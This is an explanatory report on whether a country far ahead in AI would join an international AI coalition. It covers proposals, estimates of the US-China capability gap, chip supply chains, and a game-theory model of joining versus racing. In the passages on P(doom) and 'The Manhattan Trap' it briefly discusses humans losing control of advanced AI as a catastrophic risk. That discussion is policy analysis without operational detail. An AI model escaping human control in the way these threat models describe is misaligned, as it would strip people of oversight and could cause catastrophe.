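# Would a country far ahead in AI join a joint AI coalition, and could a coalition without it keep pace?

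## The leading state, the trailing states and the coalition between them

A joint AI coalition is a group of states that develop or limit advanced AI together under shared rules. Researchers have drafted plans for many such coalitions since 2023, and every plan has to account for a state that is already ahead.

Suppose nine states agree to build advanced AI together. They pool money, chips and researchers, set voting rules, and invite a tenth state whose companies are two years ahead of theirs. If the tenth joined, the nine would have the best models in the world and some say over their use. The tenth would give up some control over AI it already has in return for partners, which it needs less than the nine do. If it declines, it keeps its lead, and the nine must decide whether to continue from two years behind, knowing that the tenth may one day be strong enough to dictate terms to them.

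The tenth state is the leader, the one whose AI developers are furthest ahead. The other nine are trailing states, which can be anything from a close second to a country with hardly any AI industry. The gap is the distance between the leader and the next state or coalition, usually measured in months.

### Three arrangements that go by the name of coalition

In a joint development project, several governments pay for and oversee one effort to build advanced AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very powerful AI, describes a US-led project of this kind. The United States would hold a majority of the votes, and eight other founders would join it: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan,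 South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes a US-led partnership with allies, on the grounds that a country working alone can more easily hide the start of a large training run, so rivals have more cause to fear a surprise.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, whose members would stop training AI above a fixed size until they could do so safely. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction.

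The remaining arrangement is a trailing coalition, made up only of trailing states. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for one. (This is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not the David Abecassis who worked on the MIRI draft.) Its 29 authors include researchers at Oxford and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. The members would be "AI bridge powers", meaning countries with real talent, data and computing power that lack the scale to stay at the forefront alone.

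Real proposals often combine limiting AI with developing it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several that would restrict large training runs everywhere except in one international laboratory. Forethought's plan partly does the same, since its members would promise not to train frontier models outside the project. A trailing coalition could also choose to limit AI instead of building it.

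The leader gives up something different in each case. In a development project, it shares its lead but continues to get better models. Under an agreement to limit AI, it could lose its lead, and Scher and colleagues say that their draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead". A government that thought advanced AI safe might accept the project and refuse the limits, while one that thought AI likely to escape human control might well do the opposite. A coalition of trailing states asks nothing of the leader, though the leader may still support or oppose it.

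Governments have mostly formed looser groupings. The United States leads Pax Silica, an arrangement to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan joined both groups within about three weeks, partly for investment and partly for a voice in setting standards.

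Trailing states came closest to acting on their own in September 2026, when Finland and Norway led some twenty countries and the EU in issuing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories want mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes them all as arguably "middle powers", states with some influence but far less than the United States or China, and notes that the statement is so far "just a call to action". The statement does not commit anyone to build anything or to stop building.

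### AGI, frontier models and compute

Much of the argument about joining depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do nearly all economically useful mental work, but definitions differ. Forethought's note on the joint project requires a system that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can, and more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* requires only that the system match the most capable humans on cognitive tasks, with no condition about cost. A system that matched the best scientists but cost more to run than their salaries would meet only the second definition, so two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether the leader has reached AGI.

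Superintelligence would come after AGI. Scher and colleagues use the term for AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want to halt development before either is reached, because an AGI that could do AI research might speed up work on its successors. For the same reason, a lead of a few months could matter far more in AI than in an industry such as shipbuilding.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. Because the frontier moves, a coalition that needs two years to match today's best model will by then be behind a newer one. For this reason, Abecassis and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI states" for countries that can independently develop, deploy and continuously improve such models.

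Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Training sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, and inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of elementary arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). The MIRI draft would require approval and monitoring for training from 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP upwards and would forbid it above 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model.

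More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, so treaty drafters use it as a rough first filter for danger. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare set thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Better algorithms and data also let developers get more out of the same compute each year. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) points out that a fixed ceiling on compute would therefore slow AI development without stopping it. The MIRI draft also restricts research for this reason.

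Compute costs also make pooling attractive. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users. States that share one training run can split the large fixed cost and each pay for their own use. Abecassis and colleagues base much of their case on this. However, several small budgets may still add up to less than one large one.

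### Who designs, makes and equips the chips

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, most of which depend on a handful of firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, whose extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The supply chain also includes many other suppliers. According to Brookings, Europe, Japan and South Korea sell the American technology industry products including optics, measuring instruments, wafers, chemicals and other materials, and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip).

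A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that very few firms or states control, so whoever controls it can hold up every later step. Several chokepoints lie in trailing states, which gives those states bargaining power even if their own models are poor. But US export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms produce with American technology, and trailing states need the finished chips. Noetra, a Japanese initiative to build AI models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so Japan's effort at independence will run on hardware that the US government can restrict.

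The narrow supply chain would also make an agreement on limits easier to verify. Chips are physical, expensive and countable, so inspectors can track them from a few factories to the data centres that house them. Inspectors cannot track ideas for better algorithms in this way.

### Who leads today

American companies make the most powerful models (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026), and the United States holds about three quarters of the world's AI compute, by the blueprint's figures. China comes next, about seven months behind by the estimate that Finke uses. China could still take the lead. A Forethought newsletter expects American companies to build superintelligence but calls it "genuinely unclear" which country will do so first. If China pulled ahead, the United States would be the trailing state considering whether to invite others,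 and the same reasoning about who gains from joining would apply with the two countries' roles switched.

### Whether the leader joins, and whether the others go ahead

The leading state will compare what it expects to get as a member with its outside option, which is what it expects to get by staying out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats entry into an AI treaty as a choice made by players with unequal starting points. One of them may be so likely to win the race alone that it would gain little from an agreement on equal terms. The trailing states can then make joining more attractive to the leader by adding a concession, such as money, votes or a guaranteed supply of chips.

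The leading state's refusal to join does not settle whether the other states should form a coalition without it. Such a coalition would not necessarily be pointless, nor would the others necessarily have to build one.

The trailing states compare membership with their own alternatives, which include buying access to the leader's models and using open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. The leader's refusal to join shows what the leader expects from membership, but it is very weak evidence about those alternatives.

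Countries that trail the United States have reasons both for and against building a model of their own. In June 2026, less than two weeks after the American developer Anthropic announced that it would open its Mythos model to institutions in fifteen partner countries, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Mythos and a related model for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings. The episode is a fair argument for these countries having their own model. But Brookings also notes that Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier cost very little to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for building another. The Forethought newsletter instead recommends that American allies help the United States and use its need for them in the contest with China as leverage.

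The answer also depends on what the coalition is for, since a development project can be useful without catching the leader. Abecassis and colleagues think bridge powers can reach the frontier together, but that a partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to raise its members' productivity and reduce their dependence on foreign systems. Keeping pace means holding the gap constant or narrowing it, which is a more modest aim than matching the leader's best model. A project might be worth its cost even if it didn't keep pace.

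An agreement to limit AI is in a harder position if the leader stays out, because it restrains its members while the most advanced developers remain free to continue. MIRI's researchers argue that such an agreement can work without every state if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That condition is hard to meet when the missing state designs most of the chips.

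Finally, the trailing states may have to act before the leader answers. In Forethought's plan, a small group of democracies forms a coalition first and then negotiates with the United States, because states have more bargaining power together than separately. The plan lists threatening to build a rival AI as one source of leverage. A US refusal today would then be a reason for the other states to organise, in the hope of a better answer later.

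Organising a coalition could also harden Washington's refusal to join. Brookings expects that Washington might respond to a collective effort with licence conditions on advanced chips or pressure through security ties. It cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which tells governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. But the wording is broad enough to cover a joint project by Europe, Japan and South Korea, and those governments would have to consider the risk of losing American chips before training their first joint model.

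## What counts as a large lead in AI

Finke writes that states' incentives when they enter an agreement on limits "may depend sensitively on the gap" between the leading state and the second. The size of a lead depends on the rival, the measure and the date, and much of the disagreement about the AI race comes from leaving one of these out.

### Months, scores, compute and use

The usual measure of a lead in AI is time. A state is seven months ahead if its rival's best model today is about as good as the state's own best model was seven months ago. This measures how long the rival took to match an older model, but not how much better the leader's newest model is.

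Researchers can measure a lead in AI with a capability index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A lead can look quite different in index points than in months. In May 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by four months on average since January, or eight ECI points. Eight points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. So the open models were four months behind, but the gap in scores equaled about eight months of OpenAI's progress. This suggests that the best closed models had recently improved unusually fast.

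*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the same thing on another index. As of June, GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, scored 51, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already scored 60.

A state's compute indicates what it could build next. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.

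Finally, a state can lead in using AI. China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024 and has about two million robots in operation, 4.5 times Japan's total, according to industry figures that Brookings cites. Many of these robots contain little AI, so the count mostly measures how ready Chinese factories are to adopt it. The United States does better at selling AI software. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* (2026). Armed forces disclose little about the AI they use, so outsiders can hardly rank states on military use.

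The United States leads China in models and compute but trails it in industrial robots. A country can also have the best models while its companies use a rival's. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. A government that mainly wants to reach AGI first should care most about models and compute, since it will not use the robots already in factories to train the next model.

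### How far ahead the United States is

Finke's figure of seven months comes from a 2026 analysis by Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, with data to December 2025. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and measures how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It grows until Chinese developers release a better model, then shrinks. The 14-month gap came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. American developers have held the top score since 2023.

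US government testers reached a similar answer by another method. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on which questions each model gets right. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds.

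*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and a smaller set of long attacks on simulated networks. The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the long attacks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI treats the result on long attacks as weaker evidence and warns against applying either figure to skills other than hacking. These gaps are between open and closed models, but the gap between China and the US is similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed.

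Later estimates are a little higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from 16 October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months on cyber skills. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on copying took effect. The 2026 figures thus range from about four to nine months, but they measure different things, so they don't establish a steady trend.

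Other countries are further behind. Mistral, a French company, released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025 with an ECI score of about 135, when OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147 and the best Chinese models about 139. That comparison is old, but Brookings says Mistral has since expanded into hosting other developers' models. Brookings also doubts that Mistral's path supports Europe's strategy of separate national efforts. Epoch's list of notable models released in 2025 includes eight from South Korea, 59 from the United States and 35 from China, and Brookings judges that Korean models do not match the best American or Chinese ones.

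These governments can use Chinese open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier, but the models they can build themselves are much further behind.

### What a month is worth

A model's time horizon helps show what a seven-month gap in AI means. It is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In software engineering, time horizons double about every four months, according to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* If the gap is *g* months and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the leader's model can handle tasks 2<sup>*g*/*d*</sup> times as long as its rival's can.

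If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a country with a seven-month lead has models that can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long as its rival's can (2<sup>1.75</sup>). When the rival's model can do a job that takes a person ten hours, the leader's can do one that takes 34. If the doubling time is seven months, the same lead gives a factor of only 2.

| Gap | Factor if horizons double every 4 months | Factor if they double every 7 months |
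|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 64 | 11 |

A gap can therefore stay the same in months while widening in capability. The top ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, so a seven-month gap now covers nearly twice as many points. The table also assumes that both sides improve at the same steady rate, which would be false if a lead in AI helped the leader improve its AI faster.

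Being able to do tasks 3.4 times as long does not make a model 3.4 times as useful or its owner 3.4 times as powerful. On a job that takes a person ten minutes, it may do no better than the weaker model. In other cases, a model can do something that one a few months behind cannot. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run code of their choice on 20 of them on average, while Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, did so on none.

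### Why the published gap may be wrong

Outsiders usually date a model by its public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. The two months are one writer's estimate, but release dates plausibly understate the lead. Outside testers may also be unable to run a model that its developer offers only to a few partners.

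Public tests can also hide a gap, because developers choose which results to publish and may train their models to do well on well-known tests. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was only two months behind, while CAISI estimated eight. On one set of competition maths problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it describes its data as imperfect.

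Other errors can make the lead look larger than it is. AISI did not tune the open models for its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities. Testers who run Chinese models through outside hosting companies may also get worse answers than the developer's own service would give.

Compute figures also overstate the lead because Chinese developers learn from American models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers. IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should put the United States about 13 months ahead, and that distillation cuts this lead by about half. ChinaTalk thinks the benefit of following is somewhat larger, since latecomers can also buy training data more cheaply and copy methods that American labs have already tested. It concludes that China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind without these advantages.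 ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence on distillation is thin, so the estimate of 13 or 14 months is much less certain than the estimate of six or seven.

American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. ChinaTalk doubts this will be enough for coding, where customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and can test whether the code works. If the safeguards hold, the gap could widen towards 13 months even if the United States got no more chips.

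### Why states may disagree about who is ahead

In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". Stanford University's AI Index gave a figure of 2.7% in April, according to The Next Web (2026), which cites scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In March, the best American model scored 1,503 there and the best Chinese model scored 1,464.

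On the standard scale for these ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This is more informative than saying that the lead is 2.7% of the lower score, which means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The lead is narrow, but it is compatible with a gap of seven months, because people who ask everyday questions may hardly notice a difference that is obvious in a 20-hour hacking task.

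Washington and Beijing could therefore both quote accurate figures and still disagree about whether the United States has much of a lead. They also have reasons to choose different figures. China Daily is a state newspaper, and a shrinking gap reflects well on China. American opponents of slowing down also prefer figures that show a small gap. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that every month counts.

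Many Americans also worry about Chinese advantages that model tests don't measure. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, discusses several in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but argues that extra power cannot make up for the advanced chips it lacks. She also doubts fears of a brain drain, since 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. These are good reasons not to expect China to overtake the United States within a year or two, but they are less reassuring to a government planning for the 2030s, when China may make better chips of its own.

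### When a lead is large enough

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. For a country deciding whether to join a coalition, a lead is large if the country expects to win without the others. Winning here means reaching the level of AI the country cares about, such as AGI, before any rival, and staying ahead long enough to benefit from being first.

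No fixed number of months guarantees that a lead is large enough. Suppose a government thinks AGI is three years away, that its lead could shrink by six months before then, and that it would need six months alone with AGI to secure its position. It needs a lead of a year today, so seven months is too little. If it thinks AGI is only a year away, that its lead could shrink by two months at most, and that three months alone with AGI would be enough, it needs a lead of five months, so seven is more than enough.

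The American lead over China probably does not meet this test today. The United States is the favourite, with far more compute and the top score in every year since 2023. But the gap has varied by ten months since then, which is more than its current size, and China has followed closely with a fraction of the chips. American insiders do not sound confident of winning alone either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than their lead. Such statements are evidence because the test depends on what the leader expects, but people who want faster progress or tighter export controls have reason to stress how close the race is.

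Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed loopholes in export controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from both measures. A lead that long would count as large under many more assumptions than a seven-month lead does.

The American lead is already large over every country except China. No developer in Europe, Japan or South Korea looks likely to reach AGI before the American companies do. The United States would still depend on these countries despite its lead, because it needs Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory for the chips that its models run on.

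## When joining pays a state that is ahead

A state that expects to win an AI race may still prefer an agreement, because the race could end in war or in AI that nobody controls, which would make winning worthless. An agreement gives the leader less than a victory would, but it lowers that risk. Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely the leader is to win, how much it wants to win and how dangerous it thinks the race is.

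### The leader's choice in numbers

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, includes a simple model of this choice. They built it to find out when two powers would keep an AI agreement they had already made, and then applied it to the decision to join one. Each power either cooperates or races, and four quantities determine which is better for it:

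- Cooperation, in which both sides keep roughly the power they have now, has a value of 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological advantage without a catastrophe. If U(W) is 2, the state values winning twice as much as cooperation.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, for example through a war or the loss of control over AI. A catastrophe has a value of 0, and so does losing the race.
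- The last quantity is the state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe.

A state that stays out can expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × its chance of winning. If this product is above 1, the state does better outside than in an equal agreement.

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie use their own judgment to set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. For the 10% risk, they started from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They went higher because the respondents allowed for the possibility that states would coordinate, and probably left out a great-power war caused by the race.

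With these values, the state is better off staying out only if its chance of winning is above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%.

Aarne and Petrie say that, given plausible values, a leader with an 80% chance of winning may still be better off joining. At the values in their own example, it would be better off staying out. They don't work this case through, but their formula multiplies the value of winning (1.5), the chance of avoiding doom (0.9) and the chance of winning (0.8), so staying out is worth 1.08 and the leader would refuse an equal agreement worth 1. It would accept if it put P(doom) above about 17% rather than 10%, or valued winning at less than about 1.39 rather than 1.5. A small change in either estimate could therefore reverse its decision.

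The table applies the same formula to other values. Each entry is the highest chance of winning at which an equal agreement is at least as good as racing.

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) 5% | P(doom) 10% | P(doom) 20% | P(doom) 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | always joins | always joins |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 83% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 63% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 42% | 48% |

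If winning is worth 3, even a state that is level with its rival would rather race at any of these risks. At the other extreme, a high enough risk makes joining worthwhile for a leader that is certain to win. The formula puts that level at 1 − 1/U(W), which is one in three when U(W) is 1.5. (The paper prints it as 1/U(W), which agrees with its own formula only when U(W) is 2.)

The trailing state has much more to gain from an agreement. With a 20% chance of winning, it can expect only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 from a race. If it gave the leader a concession worth 0.1, the leader would get 1.1 from the agreement, compared with 1.08 from racing, and the trailing state would still get 0.9. Any concession between 0.08 and 0.73 would leave both better off than racing. Aarne and Petrie don't assign a value to a concession, so these figures are again just their formula applied to the example.

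The calculation assumes that one state can transfer value to the other without loss, and that both measure it on the same scale. Both assumptions are roughly true for money but much less so for security. The calculation also assumes that the leader will keep the bargain later, when it may be strong enough to ignore it.

### How well the premises hold

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that losing to a rival is not as bad as extinction, since states "would likely prefer to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs". If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the leader's value outside the agreement rises only from 1.08 to 1.13, because it rarely loses, while the trailing state's rises from 0.27 to 0.49. Both can still gain from a deal, but the leader needs slightly more to join and the trailing state can concede much less.

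The value of winning, U(W), matters more to the result. A leader with an 80% chance of winning joins only if it sees a risk of at least 17% when U(W) is 1.5, 38% when it is 2, and 58% when it is 3. If the risk is 10% and U(W) is above about 2.2, the two states together expect more from racing than from cooperating, so no concession can satisfy both.

It is hard to say where a real government falls on this scale. A government that is already rich and secure may gain little from dominating others, while one that thinks AI will permanently settle its rivalry with another power may value winning far above 1.5. In *The Race to What?*, a commentary on the American debate, Bauschard (2026) doubts that the prize is as large as many assume. He asks how a slightly better frontier model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also count. If he is right,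 leaders who refuse to join are overvaluing victory, but they would still refuse because they act on what they believe the prize to be.

The model also leaves out a leader's option to use part of its lead to be more careful on its own. Suppose a leader sees a 20% risk and has an 80% chance of winning. Racing is worth 0.96 to it, so it would join. If it can slow down for a few months, cutting the risk to 8% but lowering its chance of winning to 75%, racing is worth about 1.04 and it stays out. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this gap and think it makes the model overestimate how stable very weak agreements would be, but it also matters a good deal for a state that is far ahead and deciding whether to join at all.

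The United States may be able to slow down and still stay ahead. ChinaTalk estimates that limiting American labs' compute, or their use of AI to automate research, would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. Chinese labs would also have less to learn from if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its companies. If so, staying outside a coalition is a better option for the United States than it is in the basic model. This is a forecast, and no country has yet tried such a slowdown on a national scale.

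Anthropic is trying this on a small scale. It has postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but the American lead will shrink by less than that because other American companies have not stopped and Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects.

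Writers disagree about how much risk a leader can remove in this way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and is not a fixed chance of disaster, as in a roll of dice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careless developers can make things much worse but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. The disagreement matters to whether a leader needs partners, because a state that is seven months ahead can use at most seven months for extra caution before its rival catches up. If making AI safe takes years, the state can get that time only through an agreement that includes the rival.

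Leaders also act on the risk they perceive, which may be very different from the actual risk. Finke expects governments that strongly believe in the danger to accept more intrusion and less certainty, and cites the nuclear treaties as a precedent. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. States with similar fears later accepted international inspections that they might otherwise have rejected as costly or as an attack on their sovereignty. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a leader certain to win has nothing to gain by racing once the risk reaches one in three.

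Finke also considers how the gap would affect the terms a leader wants, particularly the rule for lifting the limits. States could lift them on a fixed date, which everyone can check, or when a council of experts judged AI development safe. The council's judgment would track the danger better but leave more to argue about. Finke thinks a larger gap leaves more room for a rule that tracks the danger, provided the leader cares mainly about safety. A leader with a rival close behind would presumably worry more about whether the rival could bend the rule.

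### Whether the reasons for racing are reasons to stop

In the model, a leader can believe that the prize is huge and the danger small. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that these two beliefs are inconsistent. They examine the case for an American project to build superintelligence before China does. The project's supporters assume that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that three dangers follow from them.

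One is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to be left defenceless would have reason to attack the project's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. It would hold back if it did not understand the stakes, but the argument for racing assumes that it does. It would also hold back if it did not know about the project, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres, or if it thought it could win the race itself, in which case the leader cannot count on victory.

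Another risk is losing control of the AI. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so only a sudden leap in capability would give one state a decisive advantage. Such a leap would also leave researchers the least time to develop ways of controlling the new system, and competition would reduce spending on that work.

Even if the leading state kept control of its AI, the few people controlling the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of their country. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend. This makes winning worth less to most citizens, and perhaps to most of the government, than it first appears.

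The argument is a good reason to doubt a leader who is sure of both the value of winning and its own safety, but it does not show that such a leader should join. For a leader with an 80% chance of winning, doubling the value of winning from 1.5 to 3 raises the risk of losing control needed to make joining worthwhile from 17% to 58%. The risk would therefore have to rise sharply with the value of winning, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

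Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. These payoffs imply a very dangerous race. In Aarne and Petrie's model, with U(W) at 1.5, a state certain to win would have to put the risk at 87% before racing was worth only a fifth as much to it as cooperation. Katzke and Futerman are right that a mild preference for mutual restraint would be enough to create a trust dilemma, but a leader that sees a low risk and a large prize may not have even that.

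Another of their examples shows how such a race could start between states that only want to survive. In it, the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it built it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So the United States builds it, despite the danger to everyone. If inspections could reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%, holding back would become the safer choice.

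However, a leader with better methods than its rival has more to lose from inspections, which could expose those methods. Katzke and Futerman draw on earlier research on arms control, which found that monitoring often fails because it has to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing a state's other military secrets. They expect this problem to prevent any general agreement on military AI, because civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence, since building it would look different from most civilian work and no economy yet depends on it. The claim about economic dependence looks weaker now that American companies train their most powerful models to sell them.

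A government may also want to lead in AI without believing that the lead would bring a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman describe the main American view in 2024 as a wish to keep a general technological lead over China, which need not involve a race to superintelligence. By their argument, such a government has little reason to join an agreement, because it expects neither a decisive advantage nor great danger from superintelligence.

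### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies called for a slower race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that developers must slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. Two days later, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' worries as overblown or self-serving. Later that month, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

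The companies and the president seem to agree that winning matters. Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and he wants to go more slowly while staying ahead. He and Trump differ mainly on the risk. In the model, a government that sees a large prize and hardly any danger will refuse equal terms. With U(W) at 3 and P(doom) at 2%, it would refuse even with only a 35% chance of winning.

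The United States and China nevertheless held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Their statements, printed side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, though the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

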